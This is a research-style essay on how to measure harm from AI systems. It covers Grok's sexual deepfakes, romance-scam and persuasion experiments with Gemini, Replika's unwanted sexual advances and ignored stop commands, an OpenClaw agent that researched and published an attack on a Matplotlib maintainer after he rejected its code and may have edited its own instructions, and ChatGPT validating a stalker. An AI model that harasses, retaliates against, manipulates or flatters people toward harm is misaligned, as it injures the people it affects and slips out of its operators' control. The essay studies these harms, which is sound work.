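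On 8 January X limited image creation through Grok's account to paying users, and the number of images fell significantly. On 14 January, according to Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month*, X announced that Grok's account would refuse, even for paying users, to put real people into bikinis or similarly revealing clothes. Grok then largely ignored requests for bikinis, though it still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. These changes show that xAI could have prevented most of the public images by introducing the same limits before 31 December. They don't show that people stopped making sexual images, because Grok's own app and website still let users make them in private, where nobody could count them.

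#### The company's defence and the regulators

X blamed users for the images rather than arguing that the images would have existed anyway. At the start of January its safety account warned that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face consequences, as Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) reports. The warning did not address how much Grok had helped these users. Later that month X said it had "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation and non-consensual nudity. X and xAI did not respond to the Times.

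Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, cites a report that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025. European law requires X to assess the risks of its service every year, but none of its three risk reports mentioned Grok, and one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material on X as a low risk.

The governments of Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States began investigations in January, and the European Commission also opened one. Eleven months later, the main cases had not produced a ruling. Britain's Ofcom, which can fine X up to 10% of its worldwide revenue, moved in October to the stage of deciding whether X broke the law, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). The European investigation was still open in early December.

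The problem persists. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reports that in June, Wired found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's website. The News International also cites a Reuters finding that Grok still made sexualised images of people when the user had said that those people did not consent. Before its stock market listing, Musk's company SpaceX put the legal risks connected with Grok at more than €460 million.

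### Scams and abusive messages

For text, researchers can compare an AI with a human directly. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) describes such an experiment on romance-baiting, in which a scammer builds an emotional relationship with a stranger before asking for money. Criminal groups now use people to run these scams, many of them trafficked or coerced, who each manage dozens of conversations at once. The researchers told 22 participants they would be talking to two people, but one was a human operator and the other was a language model set up to imitate the way people text.

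Participants trusted the model significantly more than the human. 46% complied with the model's request and 18% with the human's, which would be about ten people and four. *Synthetic Trust Attacks* (2026) reports that the conversations lasted a week and that popular safety filters detected none of the romance-baiting dialogues.

The experiment is small, and complying with a researcher's request is not the same as sending a stranger one's savings. A professional scammer might also do better than the human operators did. But the model only has to match a human to help scammers a great deal. If it does, a criminal group no longer needs a worker for every few dozen victims, and the number of victims is limited only by how many people the group can contact. One possible benefit is that criminals who automate the work may have less reason to enslave people to do it.

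This result does not carry over to stalking, impersonation or abusive messages, which need experiments of their own. Anyone can write an insult, so an AI adds almost no skill there. It could add more in time and number of victims, for example by writing 200 different messages for 200 new accounts after the victim has blocked the first. It might add skill in impersonation, where a harasser has to sound like the victim's sister. These are guesses about where to look, and the size of the effect could differ a great deal between them. (A chatbot that encourages a stalker is a separate problem, because it may change what the stalker wants.)

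### The second picture of the same person

When people say that something is already on the internet, they usually mean general material, such as a pornographic video or the design of a weapon. A fake nude picture of a particular woman is not on the internet until somebody makes one, even if the tools for making it are widely available. The picture harms her, and she had no part in the decision to make it. On 5 January one woman replied to a sexualised image of herself on X by writing, "I didn’t give you my permission". The long existence of image editors does not answer her objection.

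A new sexual deepfake can still harm a woman when similar pictures of her already exist, although the argument that it adds little looks stronger in that case. At its peak in 2023, the deepfake site MrDeepFakes hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people, an average of about 11 each. The argument holds for an attacker seeking information, who learns nothing new from a second copy of the same instructions. But a new picture may reach people who never saw the others, such as the victim's employer or her children, and she learns from it that somebody is still doing this. She also has to go through the removal process again, which can be slow. On 15 January, 29 of the 101 sexualised images of children in the Center's sample were still publicly accessible on X.

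Later pictures may well do less harm than the first. Suppose the first does ten units of harm and each later one does two. Twelve pictures then do 32 units, and more than two thirds of that comes from the later eleven, even though each does much less harm than the first. For a film star with thousands of fakes, the next one may add close to nothing, but a schoolgirl with one picture in circulation is far from that point.

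The fact that each new picture injures the person again is an answer to "there are already pictures like this", but not to "he would have made this picture on another site". If he would have made the same picture elsewhere, refusing his request doesn't protect anyone.

### When one service closes

There is good evidence that some users move to other sites after a ban. When Reddit banned its main deepfake forum, many members went to MrDeepFakes, which became the largest community of its kind. Civitai later banned AI models of real people, and about 5,000 of them reappeared on Hugging Face, according to investigations cited in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025). *Deepfakes on Demand* had found almost 35,000 such models, most of them on Civitai. If the two counts cover roughly the same models, about one in seven reappeared on Hugging Face. Others may have gone to places that nobody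 has counted, and copies downloaded before the ban still work.

MrDeepFakes closed in 2025, a week after it became clear that the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes this kind of abuse a federal crime in the United States, would pass. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, studied three other forums, each with separate sections for different kinds of pornography. They used the other sections to estimate how active the deepfake sections would have been without the law and the closure. On all three forums, people shared and requested more deepfakes than estimated, and in some cases new contributors appeared.

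So closing the best-known site does not end the activity, but it can reduce the total even if posts increase elsewhere. If MrDeepFakes had carried 1,000 posts a month and the other forums gained 300, s would be 0.3, and 700 posts would have disappeared. Estimating s requires comparing the gains with the losses, and some of the lost posts may have moved to private channels. Open Measures' *4chan Users Are Sharing Tools and Tips for Homebrewing AI Deepfake Porn* finds that as the legal risk of sharing such images grows, some users are learning to make them privately. This is displacement, but a picture that nobody else sees does less damage than one posted under the victim's name.

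This evidence is also mostly about enthusiasts. People who join a deepfake forum or install a model on their own computer will put up with inconvenience, like the determined attacker, but someone who asked Grok for a bikini picture because everyone else was doing it may not. So s could be high among enthusiasts and low among casual users, who were probably a large part of the surge on X.

Refusing also burdens honest users less here than in chemistry or computer security, where students and professionals ask the same questions as attackers. Few people have a good reason to undress a stranger in a photograph. The burden grows as companies broaden their rules. For example, a rule against showing any real person in a bikini also stops a swimwear shop from editing pictures of its own model.

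Governments can reduce displacement to other services by acting against many at once. The European Union's ban on AI systems that make non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material took effect on 2 December 2026. Companies may not offer an AI system there without adequate technical safeguards against such images, so the rule covers general image generators as well as sites built for the purpose (Kitson, 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*). Nine of the ten largest nudification sites were still online that day, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026), so someone turned away by one could easily have found another. The ten sites had drawn more than 38 million visits in October, over six million of them from the EU.

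## Harm that the AI starts without being asked

The first premise of the availability argument is that someone is seeking the harmful thing, as when a person uploads a classmate's photo to a nudification site to get a fake nude. Sometimes nobody is seeking it, so the AI is not helping an attacker or replacing a search. For example, a chatbot may make a sexual advance to a user who was describing a bad day at work, or an AI agent (a model that uses software tools to carry out tasks with little supervision) may publish insults about a stranger while doing an ordinary job.

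The substitution share, s, is therefore zero, and the formula shrinks to:

added harm = q × hA

Even mild harm counts in full when the AI starts it without being asked. Suppose a chatbot has 1,000 sexual conversations with people who asked for them, and each does one unit of harm. If 900 of those people would have found something equally harmful elsewhere, the chatbot adds 100 units of harm. If it instead makes 1,000 unwanted advances, and each does only a fifth of a unit, it adds 200.

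The formula also leaves out what the user came for. If someone opens an app to talk about a bereavement and the AI makes a sexual advance, they lose the conversation they wanted.

### Who asked, and who did the harm

Anthropic trains its Claude models with *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how they should behave. It calls an output instructed if an operator or user explicitly requested it, and uninstructed if nobody did and the model produced it on its own judgement. It generally holds uninstructed behaviour to a higher standard. It also generally treats direct harm, which the AI does itself, as worse than facilitated harm, which happens through the free actions of somebody else.

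Askell and colleagues compare this with how we judge people. A financial adviser who moves a client's money into bad investments unasked is more to blame than one who does it on the client's orders. A locksmith who breaks into a house is more to blame than one who teaches a lockpicking class to a future burglar. They add that all four may have done wrong.

These examples are about blame, but the counterfactuals differ in the same way. A client who insists on a bad investment could have placed the order through another adviser, but a client whose adviser acted unasked would otherwise still have the money. Similarly, the burglar could have taken another class, but the family whose house the locksmith broke into would most likely not have had a break-in that night.

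Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of AI Companionship*, made similar distinctions when they sorted harmful conversations with the companion chatbot Replika. They call an AI that starts the harm a perpetrator if it carries the harm out itself, as with a sexual advance, and an instigator if it leads the user towards something harmful, for example by bringing up drugs. When the user starts the harm, the AI is a facilitator if it joins in or helps, and an enabler if it only approves or fails to object. The availability argument is about facilitators, and applying it to a perpetrator means assuming a request that the user never made.

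### Why a test of ability misses it

Two chatbots can be equally able to write an explicit scene but differ in propensity, which is how often a model does something in ordinary use. Suppose one never brings up sex unless the user does, while the other brings it up unprompted in one conversation in 10,000. If the second has ten million conversations a day, it starts 1,000 unwanted sexual conversations daily. A test that asks each chatbot to write an explicit scene would give them the same score. An uplift trial would not distinguish them either, because people can already find explicit stories with a search engine, so neither chatbot would show much uplift.

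Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, argue that capability and propensity need different mathematics. In a standard model of capability, the chance of success at a task depends on the AI's ability, θ, and the task's difficulty, b:

P(success) = σ(a(θ − b))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, and a sets how steep it is. More ability never lowers the chance of success. With a propensity, θ is the strength of a tendency, and an AI can fail by having too much of it as well as too little. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues therefore multiply a rising curve by a falling one:

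P(success) = A × σ(a(θ − b₁)) × σ(a(b₂ − θ))

Success is likely only if the tendency lies between the lower limit, b₁, and the upper limit, b₂. (A scales the curve so that its peak is 1.) One of their examples offers a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The 50% chance is worth the most on average, at $15. A model that is too cautious takes the $10, and a reckless one gambles on the $500, even though both can calculate these averages.

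The researchers pushed six families of language models towards or away from four tendencies, including risk aversion and a readiness to answer questions beyond the model's knowledge. Propensities estimated from one set of tasks predicted behaviour on others, and propensity and capability together predicted it better than either alone. None of the four tendencies was sexual or aggressive, and the researchers induced them on purpose. The experiments therefore show that a propensity can be measured, but not how often any product harasses its users. The best evidence of how often that happens comes from users.

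### Unwanted advances from Replika

Replika had more than ten million registered users by October 2024. Its maker, Luka, marketed it as "a companion who cares", and app stores listed it under health and fitness. For *AI-induced Sexual Harassment* (2025), Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi collected 154,315 English-language Replika reviews from the US Google Play Store, dated September 2017 to October 2023. They dropped very short and very long reviews and kept only those that software classed as negative, which left 35,105.

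The researchers defined online sexual harassment as unwanted sexual behaviour on a digital platform that makes a person feel offended, humiliated or intimidated. Two people applied the definition to 500 reviews and agreed almost perfectly. GPT-3.5 then screened all 35,105 negative reviews and flagged 1,040. Human checkers rejected 240 of these as false alarms. The remaining 800 are 2.3% of the negative reviews and 0.5% of all the reviews collected. Nobody made a similar check of the 34,065 reviews that GPT-3.5 did not flag, so the true number may be higher.

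| What the reviewer described | Reviews | Share of the 800 |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual behaviour that continued despite objections | 177 | 22% |
| Unwanted sexual photos, or requests for the user's photos | 106 | 13% |
| Sexual or romantic talk that led to an offer of a paid subscription | 93 | 12% |
| Failure of controls such as downvotes, stop commands or relationship settings | 85 | 11% |
| Sexual behaviour very early in the conversation | 79 | 10% |
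| Disturbing role play | 23 | 3% |
| Harassment without enough detail to classify | 317 | 40% |

Some reviews fit more than one row. One reviewer had set Replika to act as a brother so that it would not flirt, and it flirted anyway. Twenty-one reviewers said they were minors, including one in elementary school. The store does not show reviewers' ages, so nobody can confirm that those 21 were minors or say how many of the others were.

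App reviews are poor evidence of how common the problem was. Upset users are more likely to write one than contented users, but many upset users delete the app without writing anything. The 800 reviews, mostly a sentence or two long, can't show what share of Replika's users were affected. They also give only the user's side, and someone who flirted first might not mention it. This matters least for the 177 reviews about persistence, because once a user has said no, further advances are uninstructed, whoever started the flirting.

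Screenshots can show what both the user and the AI wrote. Zhang and colleagues gathered 35,390 posts and conversation excerpts that Replika users had shared on Reddit up to March 2023. People coded 2,000 of them and GPT-4o coded the rest. Together they classed 1,678, about 5%, as sexual misconduct, which covers both advances the user had objected to and any sexual conversation with an underage user. The 5% is not a rate of harassment, because people share the conversations they find remarkable. The excerpts show how hard it can be to decide who started something. In one role play, a user who had asked for a story wrote that they were falling to the ground, and Replika replied by shooting them in the head, which the user had not asked for.

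The timing of the complaints suggests that Luka's own decisions mattered. According to Namvarpour and colleagues, complaints surged around September 2022, when Replika's avatars became able to send selfies, some of them erotic. They peaked at 2.97% of a month's reviews in December 2022, when Luka extended erotic selfies to male avatars. (The paper's text dates the peak to December 2023, but its data end two months before that.) After Italy's data protection authority barred Replika from using Italians' personal data in early 2023, Luka restricted erotic role play and complaints fell sharply. The link is uncertain because news coverage was changing at the same time and may have affected what people wrote about. The models involved are also now several generations old.

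### The agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer who helps maintain Matplotlib, a free charting library that programmers download about 130 million times a month. In February 2026, an account called MJ Rathbun submitted a request to change the code so that it ran slightly faster. The account belonged to an AI agent running on OpenClaw, software that lets people operate agents on the internet with little oversight. Shambaugh closed the request because, as he explains in an extract in Daring Fireball's *An OpenClaw AI Agent Wrote and Published a Hit Piece* (2026), Matplotlib requires a human who understands any new code to take responsibility for it.

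The agent looked up Shambaugh's past work and personal information, wrote about 1,100 words accusing him of prejudice and insecurity, and published them on its blog. Willison (2026), in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, records that it then posted a link in the Matplotlib discussion with the advice "Judge the code, not the coder". The Decoder's *An AI agent got its code rejected* reports that the post accused Shambaugh of protecting "his little fiefdom", and that the agent later published an apology. By then the attack had done some damage. In his own series of posts about the case, also titled *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the comments he saw online took the agent's side.

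The agent's operator came forward anonymously after several days. In the statement that Shambaugh published, the operator describes the agent as a "social experiment" to see whether it could fix bugs in scientific software. The operator claims to have supervised it with replies of five to ten words, such as "you respond, dont ask me", and not to have read the attack before it went online. After the criticism began, the operator told the agent to act more professionally but kept it running for six days after the attack. (The statement also includes the words "I did tell it what to say", apparently a slip for "did not".) By 21 February the operator had deleted the machines it ran on, according to Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?*

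The operator also released the file of plain-English instructions that defined the agent's personality. The file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions to have strong opinions, call things out and not stand down if it was right. It also included instructions, in cruder words, not to be unpleasant or leak private information. Nothing in it mentioned attacking anyone. The agent could edit the file, and the operator did not know when the line about not standing down had appeared, so the agent may have written some of its own instructions.

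Shambaugh gives a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, 20% that the operator ordered or approved the attack, and 5% that a human wrote it while posing as an AI. As evidence that the agent acted without direction, Shambaugh found that it had been active day and night for 59 hours and published the attack eight hours in. Its long posts also followed one another too quickly for a person to have researched and written them. But the operator is anonymous, has released no logs and could have sent the agent messages throughout. Willison thought the attack looked like something an OpenClaw agent might do by itself, but noted that prompting one to do it is trivial.

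On Shambaugh's figures, there is a one in four chance that someone wanted this attack. Even that person might not have spent hours researching and writing it by hand. If we assume, for illustration, a 50% chance that they would have, the chance that Shambaugh would have faced a similar post without the AI is one in eight.

Shambaugh thinks it matters little which explanation is true, because personalised attacks are now easy to produce and hard to trace, and one person with a hundred agents could harm thousands of people. He is probably right as far as the victims are concerned, but the difference matters more to someone trying to prevent the next case. If the operator ordered the attack, the model should have refused, and a tester could check whether it does by asking for a similar post. If nobody ordered it, there was no request to refuse, and a test of refusals would have missed the problem.

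A single case cannot show a tendency. Nobody has counted how many agents had their code rejected that month and moved on. This agent also sent code to other projects and, as far as Shambaugh found, attacked nobody else.

### When the operator has half asked for it

Askell and colleagues define an output as instructed only if an operator or user explicitly requested it. Few operators explicitly request harassment, but many make it more likely. An operator who sells a flirtatious character has asked for flirting, so a flirtatious reply to an adult who chose that character is instructed. The same reply to someone who chose the "brother" setting is uninstructed, even if the operator's advertisements promised romance. Askell and colleagues allow operators to give Claude a different name and personality, but not to use that persona to deceive users in ways that could harm them.

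A target for engagement or sales is less explicit than an instruction to flirt. If an operator rewards a model for keeping people talking, and flirting does that, the model may learn to flirt without being told to. Replika's users suspected that some advances were designed deliberately. Several described a blurred sexual picture followed by an offer to unblur it for a subscription, and a language model does not build a payment page by itself. But without Luka's internal instructions, nobody outside the company can tell which advances Luka designed and which the model produced unprompted.

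Harm from a combative personality, like the one in MJ Rathbun's file, falls somewhere between instructed and uninstructed. An operator who tells an agent never to back down should expect arguments, but probably not a researched attack on a volunteer's character, so the attack was much less instructed than the argument.

When an operator does ask for the harm, somebody is seeking it, so the availability argument regains some force for the company that supplies the model. If that company refuses, the operator may switch to another, as MJ Rathbun's operator could have done, since he or she was already rotating between models from several providers. The argument helps only the supplier, because the operator decides whether the user gets an unwanted advance at all, so s is still zero for the operator's decision.

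What the user wrote matters as much as what the operator wanted. Suppose a chatbot sends the same sexual reply to three different messages.

| Message | Who wanted a sexual reply? | What would have happened without it? |
|---|---|---|
| An adult asks for an explicit scene on a service for adults | The user | Probably a similar story or video from elsewhere |
| An adult writes, "I don't want to be alone tonight" | Perhaps the user | It depends on what the user meant |
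| A child asks for help with fractions | Nobody | Help with fractions |

People are most likely to get the counterfactual wrong with the ambiguous message. Suppose 100 adults send it. Thirty hope for a sexual reply, and 24 of those would otherwise have found sexual material elsewhere. The other 70 want company. If a sexual reply upsets the 70 and does the 30 no harm, s is zero, because s counts only harmful episodes and each of those involves someone who was not looking for sexual material. Putting s at 0.24 would wrongly count the 24 people who were not harmed. The model could avoid nearly all of this harm by asking what the user meant, which would delay the 30 by a few seconds.

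Romero-Alvarado and colleagues' two limits fit these cases well. The adult's request sets a lower limit, because a model that is too reticent fails to do what the user legitimately wants. The child's question sets an upper limit of practically no sexual content. Testers would therefore learn little from a single score for how sexual a model's replies are unless they also recorded what each user had asked for.

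### People do it too

A defender of these products can reply that people also harass each other unprompted. Strangers send unwanted sexual messages, and programmers sometimes write furious posts when a project rejects their code. If an AI takes the place of a person who might have done the same, s is no longer zero, and the AI may even be an improvement.

The reply works when the AI actually replaces that person. Suppose 1,000 lonely adults spend the evening with a companion chatbot, which sends unwanted sexual messages to ten of them. Without it, they would have been in a chat room, where 50 of them would have received such a message. If the messages are equally upsetting, the chatbot reduces the number of people who receive one by 40. The formula would miss this benefit because it counts only episodes that involve the AI. But if 900 of the adults would otherwise have watched television,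 only five would have received an unwanted message without the chatbot, so the chatbot doubles the total.

The person the AI replaces may also be less likely than a stranger to harass the user. Many Replika users wanted something like a therapist or a trusted friend, and 24 of the 800 reviewers complained that its sexual behaviour got in the way of that support. A chatbot that helps with homework should be compared with a tutor or a parent, and very few tutors or parents would make a sexual advance to the child.

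With agents, the number of attempts can matter more than how often each one causes harm. MJ Rathbun's code was part of a surge of AI contributions that Matplotlib's volunteers were struggling to review, so most of these agents probably added to the human contributors rather than replacing them. Suppose human programmers submit 1,000 changes a year to a project, and one rejection leads to a public attack on a maintainer. If agents submit another 10,000 and are half as likely to retaliate, the maintainers face five more attacks a year.

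## Persuasion: when the AI changes what a person wants to do

An uplift trial assigns every participant the same goal, so it would not measure an AI's effect on how many people want to do harm, even if the AI doubled the number who tried.

Suppose 1,000 people who are furious with a former partner each talk about it with a chatbot. Without the chatbot, 20 of them would have harassed their former partner. The chatbot refuses to write threats or look up addresses, but it agrees that the partner deserves to suffer, and 30 of them harass their former partner. In the formula, q is 30 and s is two thirds, because 20 of the 30 cases would have happened anyway. If each case does one unit of harm, the chatbot adds ten units without giving anyone practical help. A tester who asked the chatbot to write a threat would see it refuse and find nothing wrong.

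An AI can create an aim, for example by suggesting revenge to someone who had never thought of it. It can strengthen one, so that someone who was wavering makes up their mind. Or it can license one, by telling someone who is ashamed of wanting revenge that they are entitled to it.

A chatbot can also talk people out of things. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which AI persuaded people to adopt conspiracy theories and others in which it persuaded people to reject them. If only 12 of the 1,000 had harassed their partners after talking to the chatbot, the chatbot would have prevented eight cases. The formula misses this benefit, so for persuasion it is safer to compare the total number of people who do harm with and without the AI.

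### Persuading, manipulating and agreeing

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) defines persuasion as any influence aimed at changing what a person believes or does. Rational persuasion gives people facts and reasons they can weigh for themselves. Manipulation is persuasion that bypasses a person's reasoning, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts.

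Suppose a man tells a chatbot that he is thinking of waiting outside his ex-girlfriend's office. If the chatbot explains how frightening this would be for her, and that she could go to the police, it is using rational persuasion. If it falsely tells him this is his last chance to win her back, it is manipulating him. But it might also just reply that he deserves an explanation and should go and get one. That reply agrees with what he already thinks, and may not be an attempt to change his mind.

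Cheng and colleagues' experiments on flattery suggest that agreeing with a person can still make them feel justified in what they want to do. A developer who tests only for manipulation could easily miss this, because the chatbot in the example can have this effect without frightening, lying to or pressuring the man.

### Google DeepMind's comparison with one-sided cards

Akbulut and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, tested the persuasive effect of Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people: 3,749 in the United States, 3,590 in the United Kingdom and 2,762 in India. They ran separate experiments on public policy, finance and health in each country.

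Participants first gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100. In the policy task, they rated their support for a proposal such as letting the police use live facial recognition. In the finance task, they divided an imaginary sum between a steady fund and a risky one. In the health task, they chose between two invented food supplements, one stronger but with a higher risk of side effects. They then learned more about the topic and gave their view again.

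The researchers randomly assigned participants to learn in one of three ways:

- **Cards.** They turned over cards with short arguments that favoured one side. In the policy task, the cards posed as summaries of opinions from the top Google search results.
- **AI with a hidden goal.** They exchanged at least five rounds of messages with Gemini, which had secret instructions to argue for one side but not to deceive them or invent misinformation.
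- **AI told to manipulate.** They had the same kind of conversation, but Gemini's instructions also told it to use particular manipulative tactics.

Afterwards, participants could act on their views. For instance, they could sign a petition or ask to see a financial adviser. They could also donate part of a small bonus to a campaign group, invest it, or spend it on a trial of the supplement. The researchers explained at the end that the campaign groups, funds and supplements were fictitious.

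The results below are odds ratios. The odds of an outcome are the number of people who had it divided by the number who did not. An odds ratio of 1 means the AI did no better than the cards, and 2 means it doubled the odds. In each cell, the first figure is for the AI with only a hidden goal and the second is for the AI told to manipulate. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference from the cards.

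| Outcome | Policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held their original view much more strongly | 1.39* / 1.46* | 3.53* / 4.76* | 0.73* / 1.04 |
| Changed sides | 1.83* / 2.10* | 3.05* / 3.44* | 0.79 / 1.42* |
| Signed a petition or asked for advice | 1.25* / 1.34* | 1.16 / 1.20 | 1.05 / 1.07 |
| Committed money | 1.25 / 1.25 | 1.38* / 1.52* | 1.02 / 1.16 |

Odds ratios can make effects sound larger than the percentages behind them do. The largest, 4.76, means that 49% of people strengthened their view after talking to the AI, compared with 17% after reading the cards, which is nearly three times the share. The AI changed people's views more than their actions. In the policy task, the AI with only a hidden goal raised the share who signed the petition from 34% to 39%.

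#### A test of the availability argument

One-sided articles are common online, so this study comes close to testing the availability argument for persuasion. The percentages for people who initially held the opposing view are the easiest to interpret.

| Changed sides after | Policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the cards | 31% | 35% | 46% |
| Talking to an AI with a hidden goal | 46% | 62% | 41% |
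| Talking to an AI told to manipulate | 49% | 65% | 55% |

If we assume that the AI would have persuaded everyone the cards persuaded, these figures give an estimate of s. For the AI with only a hidden goal, s is about 0.7 in the policy task (31 divided by 46) and just under 0.6 in the finance task. So in these two tasks, more than half of the people this AI persuaded would have been persuaded anyway, but a large minority would not. In the health task, the cards persuaded at least as many people as this AI did, so the availability argument holds there.

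These values of s are probably too high for ordinary life, because they apply to someone who would otherwise have read six short arguments for the same side. A web search usually turns up some opposing views, and many people would have read nothing. The study had no group who read nothing, so it cannot show how many people would have changed their minds on their own. It also cannot show how much of the AI's advantage came from the conversation itself, because people who talked to the AI may have received more information than the cards contained.

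#### Why the AI did worse on health

In the health task, the AI with only a hidden goal strengthened the existing preference of 50% of people, compared with 58% for the cards. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that Gemini's safeguards on health topics may have made it stick closely to its instructions. Participants found Gemini repetitive and gave its knowledge an average rating of 2.8 out of 5, compared with 4.1 in the finance task and 4.3 in the policy task.

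The cards probably matter too. In the health task they were made to look like reviews by members of a focus group, and they were far more persuasive than the analysts' opinions on the finance cards. Google's summary of the study, *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), reports that the AI was least effective on health. That is true relative to the cards, but the AI strengthened the view of 50% of people in the health task, compared with 42% in the finance task. The AI looks so much better in finance partly because the finance cards strengthened the view of only 17%, and better cards could have made the same AI look much less persuasive.

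#### Manipulative tactics

In the policy conversations only, the researchers also counted how often Gemini used eight manipulative tactics, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and false urgency. At least one tactic appeared in 30.3% of replies when Gemini had instructions to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it had only a hidden goal.

Another language model did the counting. It agreed with experts about 95% of the time on clear examples, but its accuracy against human raters fell to 57% on a set made up largely of borderline ones. The 8.8% is therefore a rough estimate. It is still notable, because nobody had told Gemini to use those tactics. (In the terms of Claude's constitution, the arguing was instructed, by whoever set the hidden goal, but the tactics were not.)

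The AI told to manipulate gave more than three times as many manipulative replies as the other, but this barely helped. In the policy task, it converted 49% of opponents and the other converted 46%, a difference that could easily be chance. Conversations with appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to change people's beliefs, while those that stirred up distrust of other groups, or of the people and institutions around the participant, were more likely to. These are only correlations, and Gemini may have turned to fear and guilt when somebody was already resisting. But counting manipulative tactics doesn't measure how many people change their minds, so developers need to measure both.

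In both AI conditions, Gemini had secret instructions on which side to argue for, so neither shows how it behaves without them. The closest test was a set of simulated conversations in which Gemini was instructed to help a user decide. Manipulative tactics appeared in 1.9% of its replies. But language models played the users, and in the other two conditions Gemini gave more than twice as many manipulative replies to simulated users as to real people. The rate with real users might therefore be lower.

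The results also varied by country. For example, Indian participants were more willing than British or American ones to commit themselves in the policy and health tasks, even though fewer of them strengthened their views. But Akbulut and colleagues combined the three groups, including those who read the cards, when they compared countries, so the differences may reflect how people in each country respond to such tasks whether or not an AI is involved.

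The study measures influence more than harm. Nobody took a supplement, and a person Gemini persuaded to move money into the steady fund may have been better off. King warns that behaviour in the laboratory does not necessarily predict behaviour outside it. Most people would also put up much more resistance to being talked into hurting somebody than to being talked out of one food supplement.

### AI against human persuaders

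Cards rarely change people's minds. People are more often persuaded by someone they talk to, so a human persuader is another natural baseline. Hackenburg and colleagues, several of whom work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, compared AI with human persuaders in nearly 19,000 text conversations.

The first experiment used ten British policy questions. Participants rated their agreement with a position, discussed it for about 14 minutes with either an AI or a person trying to persuade them, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

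| Persuader | Shift towards the persuader's side, compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people recruited online | 4.7 points |
| The best performers from a tournament of 1,154 people | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 points |
| AI | about 13 points |

To help the debaters do their best, the researchers let them choose the topics, paid them for about eight hours of research and offered prizes of up to £1,000. Many later returned for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool, which let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their own earlier conversations. Their slight improvement was not statistically significant, and the AI still beat them by about four points.

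The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it can provide. It wrote about 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. An earlier study by an overlapping team, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), supports this explanation. According to Akbulut and colleagues' summary, the factual richness of an AI's replies mattered more than the size of the model or how much it tailored its arguments to the individual.

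This is partly reassuring, since giving people more facts is usually a good way to change their minds. But facts can also be used to promote a bad cause, and most people cannot check 294 words of claims before the next reply arrives.

AI can also affect what people do with their own money. In the last experiment, it was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to donate to Save the Children.

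These results undermine one version of the availability argument, that people have always persuaded each other, so a chatbot is just one more voice. In these conversations, the chatbot was more effective than any of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments. A human persuader can also hold only a limited number of conversations in a day. A campaign that replaced its canvassers with AI could reach more people and persuade a larger share of them, and both would raise q.

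But all of these persuaders were typing to people they didn't know. A man deciding whether to wait outside his ex-girlfriend's office may have a brother who has known him all his life and can drive over and take his car keys. Nobody has tested whether an AI is more persuasive than someone like that brother. The experiments also gave the AI a position to defend, whereas a chatbot that just agrees with its user has none.

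### The stalker who called ChatGPT his best friend

In December 2025, a federal grand jury in Pittsburgh indicted Brett Dadig, 31, for cyberstalking, interstate stalking and threats. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Whitehall Borough Resident Charged with Cyberstalking, Interstate Stalking and Threats* (2025) describes 14 counts and 11 victims in five states, many of them women he had met at gyms. He turned up at their homes and workplaces, posted their names and locations online, and talked about breaking their jaws and fingers. When gyms in one city banned him, he moved on to another city.

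The indictment also describes Dadig's use of ChatGPT. He called it his "therapist" and "best friend" on his podcast, where he often raged against women, according to Ward's *Indictment says accused cyberstalker blames ChatGPT for condoning behavior*. He said ChatGPT encouraged him to continue the podcast because it was creating "haters", which meant money, and because the haters were "building a voice in you that can't be ignored". Court Watch's *ChatGPT Told a Violent Stalker to Embrace the Haters, Indictment Says* adds that when he asked about his future wife, ChatGPT told him to keep messaging women and to visit places where the "wife type" gathers, such as athletic communities. The indictment says he "viewed ChatGPT's responses as encouragement to continue his harassing behavior".

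Dadig pleaded guilty to 11 counts on 19 March 2026 (U.S. Attorney's Office, *Whitehall Borough Resident Pleads Guilty to 11 Counts of Cyberstalking, Interstate Stalking*, 2026). In October a judge sentenced him to nearly four years in prison and called his behaviour "profound, outrageous, and inexcusable" (WPXI, *Convicted cyberstalker sentenced to years in prison for harassing women online*, 2026).

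#### What the case shows about cause

Dadig's guilty plea establishes what he did to the women, but not whether ChatGPT made him more likely to do it, because prosecutors did not have to prove that. In the passages that Ward and Court Watch quote, the evidence for ChatGPT's replies seems to be mostly Dadig's own account of them. He may have exaggerated the replies or left out any that urged him to stop.

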